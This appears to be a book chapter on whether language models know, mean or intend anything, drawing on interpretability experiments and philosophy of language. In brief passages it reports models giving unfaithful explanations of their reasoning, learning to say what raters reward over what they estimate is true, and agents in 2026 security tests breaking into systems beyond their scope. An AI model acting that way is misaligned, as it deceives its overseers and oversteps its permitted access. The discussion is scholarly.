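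Othello-GPT is a toy model, and the moves in Othello fully determine the board, while text rarely determines the state of the world so completely. In a 2025 study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same logic to a commercial chatbot model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly continues with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might only have learned that "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" go together.

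To find out, they trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute represents that part's activity as features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as Texas. For this prompt, they traced how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output. In the resulting diagram, or circuit, the features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". There was also a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations were partly right.

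They then replaced the original model's activity for Texas with activity from a prompt about California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they used activity for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople". A fixed association between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce those answers. The model had an internal representation of the place, and its answer depended on that representation, as knowing in the tracking sense requires.

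The method warrants caution. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute reproduces the model imperfectly and doesn't explain how attention selects which parts of the text to use. The researchers also work for the company that makes the model. But they tested their explanations by changing the features and watching the output, and a wrong explanation is much less likely to pass that test than to produce a plausible diagram.

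### Good predictions without the law

Other experiments have found networks that predict well without the internal model that a person would expect. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in a very large number of simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions accurately, including in our own solar system. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

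m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers, they got expressions that made no physical sense and that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The astronomer Johannes Kepler was in a similar position before Newton. He found that the square of a planet's year equals the cube of its distance from the Sun, with both measured relative to Earth's. This rule correctly predicts that a planet four times as far from the Sun as Earth has a year of eight Earth years, but it can't predict how an apple falls. A network that has learned only the shapes of orbits will likewise do well on orbits and badly on everything else that gravity explains.

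This network was trained only on orbits, which may have done little to make it find the law. That supports the main lesson, that accurate prediction doesn't by itself force a network to find the simplest true explanation. The researchers also gave commercial language models a similar force problem in a prompt, and those models' answers didn't fit Newton's law either, though the law must have appeared many times in their training text.

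An earlier study by Vafa and colleagues shows the practical consequences. They trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, and its directions were almost always valid. But the street map that its predictions implied contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing the model to find detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

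Arithmetic is a less clear-cut case. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models add and subtract by combining many simple rules. One neuron might respond when the result falls in a certain range, and another when a number has a certain last digit. The model gets the right answer when enough of these neurons make that answer more likely. Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path produced a rough estimate of the sum, between 88 and 97, and another used the final 6 and 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

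This patchwork isn't the method taught in schools, and it may fail on longer numbers. It is still a calculation, in which internal states track the size and last digit of the sum and determine the answer. Over a limited range, it has some of the structure that the orbit and taxi models lacked and would have needed to handle new demands.

### Facts that occur only once

Critics often cite models' confident false statements as proof that models know nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explained why pretraining produces such errors even when it works as intended. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

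A birthday is an arbitrary fact, because no pattern in other facts reveals it. Suppose a training text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the text doesn't contain that birthday. By the same reasoning, if people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday the text doesn't give.

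The model can only guess those people's birthdays, and a guess is right about once in 365 times. Pretraining pushes a model towards being calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often things are true or occur. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from some small corrections, a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. That share estimates how many birthdays are missing from the text, so the people the model gets wrong need not be the ones mentioned once.

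The result is a minimum error rate for models that always answer. A system that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and one with access to a register of births could look up the dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training partly because of how developers score them. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%.

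So we should expect confident errors about obscure birthdays from a system that has learned many facts but not all. They are poor evidence that it knows nothing, just as a student's wrong guess on one exam question is poor evidence about the rest of the exam.

### Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know

The student analogy fails if a model can't tell a guess from a fact. Evidence suggests that models can, to some extent. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to answer questions and then to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. For large models, the estimated probability was fairly close to how often answers given that probability were correct. The estimates were less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question.

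Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found internal features in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish names the model has information about from names it doesn't. When they strengthened the feature for unknown names, the model declined to answer questions about famous people, and when they strengthened the one for known names, it invented details about people who don't exist.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport an invented person, Michael Batkin, plays, the model answered that it didn't know. When they activated the features for known answers, it answered that he plays chess. The mechanism can also fail without interference, because a name can be familiar even if the requested fact isn't. For example, the model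 recognizes the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and when asked for one of his papers, it named a famous one that he didn't write.

### Whether it has reasons

Knowledge in the sense of justified belief is harder to test for, partly because philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A model that reliably reaches "Austin" through Texas could meet that condition, if it has beliefs at all. Other philosophers require that the believer be able to give reasons for the belief.

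The reasons a model writes down aren't always the real causes of its answer. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, as taught in school, but it had used a different method. In another 2025 study at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. People also misreport why they believe things, so a model that does this could still have justified beliefs, but its explanations are weak evidence of them. A proof in Lean partly avoids this problem because it justifies the theorem for anyone who checks it, however the model found the proof.

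The word "belief" is also difficult to apply to a language model. GPT-3 wrote in favour of science as Sarah and against it as Bob, and it's hard to say which view it held. Post-training gives a chatbot a more stable character and more consistent answers, so it's more natural to talk about its beliefs, though one can accept every experimental result so far without doing so.

### What follows from "it only predicts text"

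"It only predicts text" describes the pretraining task, which a model can do in very different ways. A student can likewise pass a geography exam by memorizing last year's answers or by learning where things are. Othello-GPT and the taxi model both learned to predict the next item in a sequence, but Othello-GPT formed a usable representation of the board, while the taxi model formed a defective map. Nobody could have worked that out from the task alone. So the phrase can't establish that a model knows nothing, and neither can "it's a Markov chain". For current models, it also leaves out post-training.

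Pretraining rewards a true statement only when it is also the better prediction, so a model that has correctly stored Canberra as Australia's capital may still write "Sydney" if the prompt reads like the work of somebody who believes that. A false answer may come from a model that lacks the fact, or from one that has it but is predicting what a mistaken writer would say. Asking the question again in a different context, or changing the relevant features inside the model, can help distinguish these cases.

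## Whether a model can mean or intend anything

A model can have an internal state that tracks the capital of Australia and still not mean anything by writing "Canberra". To mean something, in the everyday sense, is to intend to communicate it to someone. But text can have a meaning whatever its producer intends. A photocopied "Lift out of order" notice means that the lift is out of order, even though the photocopier has no intention of communicating that. Similarly, there is a fairly good case that the words in a chatbot's answer mean something, even if the chatbot means nothing by them. Whether the model has intentions depends largely on what an intention is, and philosophers disagree about that.

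### The argument from randomness

Whether a model can intend anything doesn't depend on whether its decoder picks tokens at random. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always picking the most probable token, but that can't give a model intentions, just as it can't give it knowledge. This undermines the common argument that a model's words can't express an intention because they were drawn at random and so nothing chose them.

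Random choice is also compatible with intention. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants still intends to have dinner, and the toss only picks between options they already had a reason to consider. Likewise, the decoder draws at random from probabilities the network has computed, and if there is anything like an aim behind the text, it lies in how the network computed them.

Those probabilities can reflect words that haven't been written yet. Suppose a text so far runs "Someone who handles financial records is", and people who write this go on to name an accountant 45% of the time, an auditor 15% and a bookkeeper 40%. The right probability for the next token is then 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 for "an" and 0.40 for "a". A model can only get these probabilities right by taking the possible nouns into account. If the decoder draws "a", "bookkeeper" follows, and the words fit together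 even though the decoder picked the article at random. So next-token prediction rewards a model for taking later words into account.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows, such as "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion weights wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching off such features made the model worse at choosing "an". Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features' activity by five often corrected the error.

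### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning further ahead, using the same circuit tracing as in the Dallas and Austin example. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic says the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

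When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time, whether or not it rhymed. The rest of the line changed to suit that word, so a word the model had not yet written affected the words before it. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" activated it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

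Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) also point out that outsiders can't reproduce the experiment because the model is proprietary. They used a simpler method to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's internal vectors near the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's vectors as it ran. One of Google's Gemma 2 models had rhymed "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this kind is universal, even in models with a billion weights.

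Other researchers have found much less planning. Hanna and Ameisen count something as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. By that standard, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced a model's vector at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, this produced the other couplet's rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, although a simple program could read the coming rhyme from the vector. Those models were still relying on the last word of the first line, so they could rhyme with it without having chosen the rhyming word in advance.

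This may explain part of the disagreement. Ma and Rui note that in most open models Maar and colleagues' method worked at that same last word, so it may have changed what the model looked back at rather than a plan it had already made. Either way, the evidence refutes the argument from randomness, because some models prepare for a later word even with a random draw at each step.

But preparing for a rhyme isn't an attempt to communicate. A program that fills in crossword grids also chooses words to fit with later ones, without communicating with anyone. On the philosopher Paul Grice's influential 1957 account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect a listener partly by getting the listener to recognize that intention. The rhyme experiments don't involve a listener. Better evidence would be an internal state that represents what the reader believes, and a demonstration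 that changing this state changes what the model tries to explain.

### Models as cultural technologies

Some researchers think it's a mistake to look for a speaker in the model. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know and want. Buyers can use the price without understanding all of that information or supposing that the market intends the price. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers.

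Farrell and colleagues don't mean the comparison to belittle the models, since print helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They accept that models reorganize what people have written in new ways, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could never be an intelligent agent. But they claim that large models aren't agents and that making them bigger won't change that. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, restate this by calling it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

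Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, explains the reasoning behind this. People, and especially children, learn by trying things in the world, and culture passes on what they found. A model learns from the record of these experiments but doesn't do any of its own. This describes pretraining fairly well, but it is less accurate for models that have learned from checked answers, or that run a program, read the error message and try again. Their feedback is about code and mathematics more than the physical world, but it doesn't come from anything people wrote.

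The comparison explains well how text can be useful without a mind behind it. It is weaker as an argument that there is no mind, because librarians and translators pass on other people's knowledge and still have aims. Farrell and colleagues also write that models "simply sample and generate text and images", which doesn't explain how the network arrives at the probabilities it samples from.

### How a new sentence can borrow its meaning

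Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, work out what the cultural technology view implies about meaning. A biographer who writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" means something by it, and a printed copy of the sentence has derivative meaning, which it gets from what she meant. Even if a page falls out of the book and blows into a faulty photocopier with nobody supervising, the copy is still about Shakespeare. If models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, whatever meaning their output has must be derivative too.

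This is simple enough for verbatim copying, but a new sentence has no original. Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through simpler programs, such as one that copies single words at random from a pile of books. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by accident.

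A program that takes a real sentence and replaces each name with another might write "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That is false, and perhaps nobody had ever thought it before, but it clearly means something. The name comes from one source and the structure from another, and the program reliably preserves the structure. A correct structure isn't always enough, since swapping words can also produce "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail", which is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore require that a program be sensitive to whether its source text is intelligible. Their rough test is whether different training text would change the output in this respect. A language model trained on intelligible text writes intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would very probably write gibberish. Language models therefore pass the test, so even their new sentences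 can have derivative meaning.

By this standard, the recombined sentence "The old ferry left the station at noon" means something, even though it's false and even if no mind produced it. The claim that a model "only copies" is therefore a poor reason to think its output is meaningless, because copying is one of the main ways text keeps its meaning.

The literary scholar Ted Underwood defends the output's meaning on different grounds. In *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, he objects to the way the 2021 stochastic parrots paper ties meaning to communicative intention. He points out that historians find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes and folktale motifs, which never had a single author with a clear purpose. He's right that "meaning" often has this wider sense. But the meaning a historian finds in a nursery rhyme is mostly about the society that sang it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot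 about a medicine wants information about the medicine.

### A name that no source supplied

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have just defended. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died by execution. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably no training text ever used it for him, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses, as a copied name would.

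A defender of the cultural technology view could reply that the facts around the name do come from texts about Robespierre, and that the name gets its reference from them. Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose a harder task. The model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, invents names for its parts, and describes the picture using those names. No earlier text can have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist. (Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this but didn't test how reliably they do.)

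If the invented names refer to anything, and their reference is derivative, it must come from some person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might be its source.

| Whose intentions | How they might give the name its reference | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in post-training | They fit the model's use of words to human purposes | Models without this training can probably do the task too |
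| Developers | They meant the output to count as language, as a thermometer's maker means its readings to count as temperatures | Another team could have built the same model for a different purpose |
| The user | She intends the name to refer to whoever fits the facts | A randomly generated prompt could produce the same answer |
| The reader | Text means what readers would understand by it | Words that the wind formed in the sand would then mean something too |

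They find the reader the most promising of these but think a simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. That explanation also predicts how the model will answer further questions, such as where Starlight was born. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. If interpretationism is true, the invented names are evidence that models have intentions.

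The conclusion has conditions. Models have to succeed at the tasks, the invented names have to refer, and interpretationism has to have some chance of being true. Suppose you think there's a 30% chance that it's true. If it is, you put the chance that models have intentions at 40% before seeing the examples and 80% afterwards. If it isn't, you put that chance at 10% either way. Your overall figure rises from

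0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

to

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The examples make it more likely that models have intentions, but models probably lack them. Lederman and Mahowald claim only to offer evidence of this kind. They add that having intentions wouldn't make a model superhumanly intelligent, because rabbits and spiders have them too.

Inventing names may not matter as much as Lederman and Mahowald suggest. A drawing program that labels each new shape and reports "Shape 7 overlaps Shape 4" has also produced a new name for a new thing, and nobody thinks it has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that its programmers intended the labels to work this way, and that we can predict its behaviour better from a few lines of code than by attributing aims to it. Nobody has a comparably short description of what a language model will do. On that answer, though, the evidence for intentions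 is the wide range of behaviour that intentions would explain, and the new name is only one example of it.

### Whether a word's history is enough

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, set aside the model's intentions and ask whether its words refer to anything. In their example, ants crawling in the sand happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, texts you the same words. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano (Kurt Gödel proved it), but the ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like Luke's message or the ants' trail.

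People can refer to someone by name while knowing almost nothing true about them. Suppose everything Luke has heard about Peano comes from a single article that mistakenly credits him with Gödel's work. Luke's only real belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel better, but when Luke says "Peano", he still refers to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to talk about elms. Philosophers in the externalist tradition of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam conclude that a word refers to something largely because of its history, a chain of uses that leads back to the thing.

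This affects the second step of the octopus argument, that training supplies only form. The words in the training text have histories that connect them to things, whether or not a learner can discover those histories. If a model's use of "Peano" continues the chain, the word refers to Peano even though the model, like Luke, has never met him. Whether it does depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community in the relevant way. Mandelkern and Linzen think it appears to, but don't claim to have settled the question.

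Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that Kripke required more than a history: a person who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If a model can't intend this, the chain of reference ends at the training text. Ostertag also argues that history alone can't determine what a word refers to. The history of the word "water" leads back to oxygen as much as to water, since every sample of water contains oxygen. Something else has to explain why the word refers to the liquid and not to oxygen.

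The oxygen example is a good objection to the idea that history by itself creates reference, but a weaker objection to the idea that copies inherit reference. English speakers settled long ago that "water" refers to the liquid, and the word still refers to it when a photocopier reproduces it. A model's words could therefore refer derivatively, as Lederman and Mahowald propose, even if Ostertag is right about what people had to do to give those words their reference.

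### What an intention requires

Interpretationism is the account most favourable to models. It attributes intentions to something only when they explain and predict its behaviour better than the alternatives do. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and predicts more, so there is no reason to attribute a desire to the apple. "She wants coffee" is a short description of someone buying coffee, and it predicts that she'll try another café if this one is closed. A description in terms of her cells would be hopelessly complicated. "It's trying to fix the bug" is a similarly useful description of a model that is writing code.

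The theory's weak point is that it attributes intentions based on behaviour alone. It implies that the imaginary lookup table matching GPT-3's output would have the same intentions as GPT-3, which many people find absurd. One remedy is to require an internal state that represents the goal and guides behaviour towards it. The rhyme experiments are directly relevant to this version because the "rabbit" features represented an upcoming word and steered the line towards it. This is at most a very small aim concerning the text rather than a reader.

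Other philosophers think that neither behaviour nor internal states of this kind are enough. John Searle distinguished real intentions from those we attribute only figuratively, as when we say that a lawn is thirsty. He argued that a state can really be about something only if it is capable of becoming conscious. If he was right, models have intentions only if they're conscious, and there is no accepted test for that.

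A related view is that having aims depends on having something at stake. The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn". An animal dies if it doesn't eat, so food matters to it, and on this view its other aims grow out of such needs. A model has no similar needs, and its weights are the same after a bad answer as after a good one. But it isn't obvious that every intention requires having something at stake. Someone can intend to finish a crossword even if nothing depends on it. Defenders of the view would reply that she can care about the crossword only because she is the kind of creature that cares about things.

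Bender emphasizes accountability. A person who makes a claim can be asked to defend it and can lose her reputation if it turns out to be false. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, contrast models with encyclopedias on this point. Readers can challenge whoever signed an encyclopedia entry, but nobody in particular has vouched for a model's answer, which comes from weights shaped by the whole of its training.

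A Canadian case from 2024 shows that accountability for a chatbot's statements can be settled without deciding whether the chatbot intended anything. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. If asserting something means taking responsibility for its truth, accountability may well be necessary for assertion. In that case a chatbot can't assert anything by itself, but it could still have aims.

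### The character and the system

When a chatbot writes "I want to help you", it may be unclear whose aim this is. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing the role of a helpful assistant who wants and believes things. The system that produces the assistant's lines doesn't have to share those wants or beliefs, just as GPT-3 didn't have to share Bob's opinion of science when it wrote as Bob.

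They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object at the start and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may claim to have thought of an object, answer the questions and finally name a mouse. If the user has it generate the final answer again, it may name something else that fits all of its earlier answers. The character claimed to have an object in mind, but the system hadn't settled on one. (A newer model that writes private notes before it answers can avoid this by writing the object down.)

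The same test helps distinguish between kinds of false statement. If a chatbot is making something up, the details tend to change each time it generates the answer. If it names the same out-of-date football champions each time, it is playing someone who sincerely believes what was true when training ended. Shanahan and colleagues also describe a chatbot that plays a deceiver. They do not attribute the character's belief or deceit to the underlying system in any of these cases.

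The comparison with acting is imperfect because a human actor has aims of her own, such as earning a living, whereas Shanahan and colleagues don't suppose that the system has any aims beyond those of the role. Post-training also rewards one character so consistently that the system seldom plays any other. An interpretationist would then say that if the character's aims reliably predict what the system does, they are the system's aims. Shanahan and colleagues would resist this, but they agree that distinguishing the character's aims from the system's offers people little protection, because a chatbot playing a swindler can still persuade someone to send it real money.

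### Indifference to truth

In their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that chatbots are indifferent to whether what they write is true. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without concern for the truth, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide it. They preferred the word to "hallucination", which suggests that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, true and false answers come from the same process, whose purpose is to produce convincing text.

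"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. The paper argues that chatbots produce at least the soft kind. Whether they also produce the hard kind depends on whether they, or perhaps their designers, have such an intention. Farrell and colleagues similarly attribute hallucinations to models' having "no conception of truth and falsity".

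The charge of soft bullshit is easy to prove if lacking concern for the truth only means having no feelings about it. But an atlas has no feelings about the truth either, and we don't call it bullshit, because its makers checked the maps. So it matters whether training ties a chatbot's answers to the truth. Pretraining does so only indirectly, but post-training on checked answers does so directly, at least in mathematics and code. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features for familiar names that affect whether it answers or declines, which would be odd if its output had no connection with what it has learned.

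Training can also weaken the tie between a model's estimate of what is true and what it says. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to a statement with what it told users. After training on human ratings, the model's claims depended less on those probabilities. Raters tend to reward answers that sound good, and a model can learn to give them even when its own estimate contradicts them. So indifference to truth, in the sense researchers can measure, depends on training and isn't a fixed property of text prediction.

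### Agents with goals

In 2026, companies increasingly use language models as agents, which work on a task for a long time, using tools and checking their own results. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests. It reads the error message, changes a line and runs the tests again. If a file is missing, it looks for a copy, and if there isn't one, it writes a replacement. We can predict all of this by assuming that the agent wants the tests to pass, and we can also predict what it will do about obstacles that nobody foresaw. In some security tests in 2026, agents broke into outside organizations' systems that the tests were not meant to reach.

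For an interpretationist, this persistence is much stronger evidence of aims than an invented name for Robespierre. It is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to libraries, since a library doesn't try another approach when the first one fails. Farrell and colleagues did contrast large models with "more agentive systems", so they could say that their comparison doesn't cover an agent with tools. For someone who requires consciousness or bodily needs, persistence makes no difference, because a system can pursue a goal for days without feeling anything or having anything to lose.

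Pursuing a goal isn't the same as trying to tell somebody something, but an agent pursuing a goal may send messages that look like attempts to communicate. Suppose another program is using a file the agent needs, so the agent writes to the user, "Please close the spreadsheet so that I can save the results." The message serves the agent's goal only if the user understands what the agent needs. If the agent omits the message when the user has already closed the spreadsheet, and rephrases it when the user closes the wrong one, its messages depend on what the user knows and has understood. That comes close to what Grice's account requires, and an interpretationist could reasonably call it a communicative intention. On Searle's view, the intention would still be only figurative, like a lawn's thirst, unless the agent turned out to be conscious.
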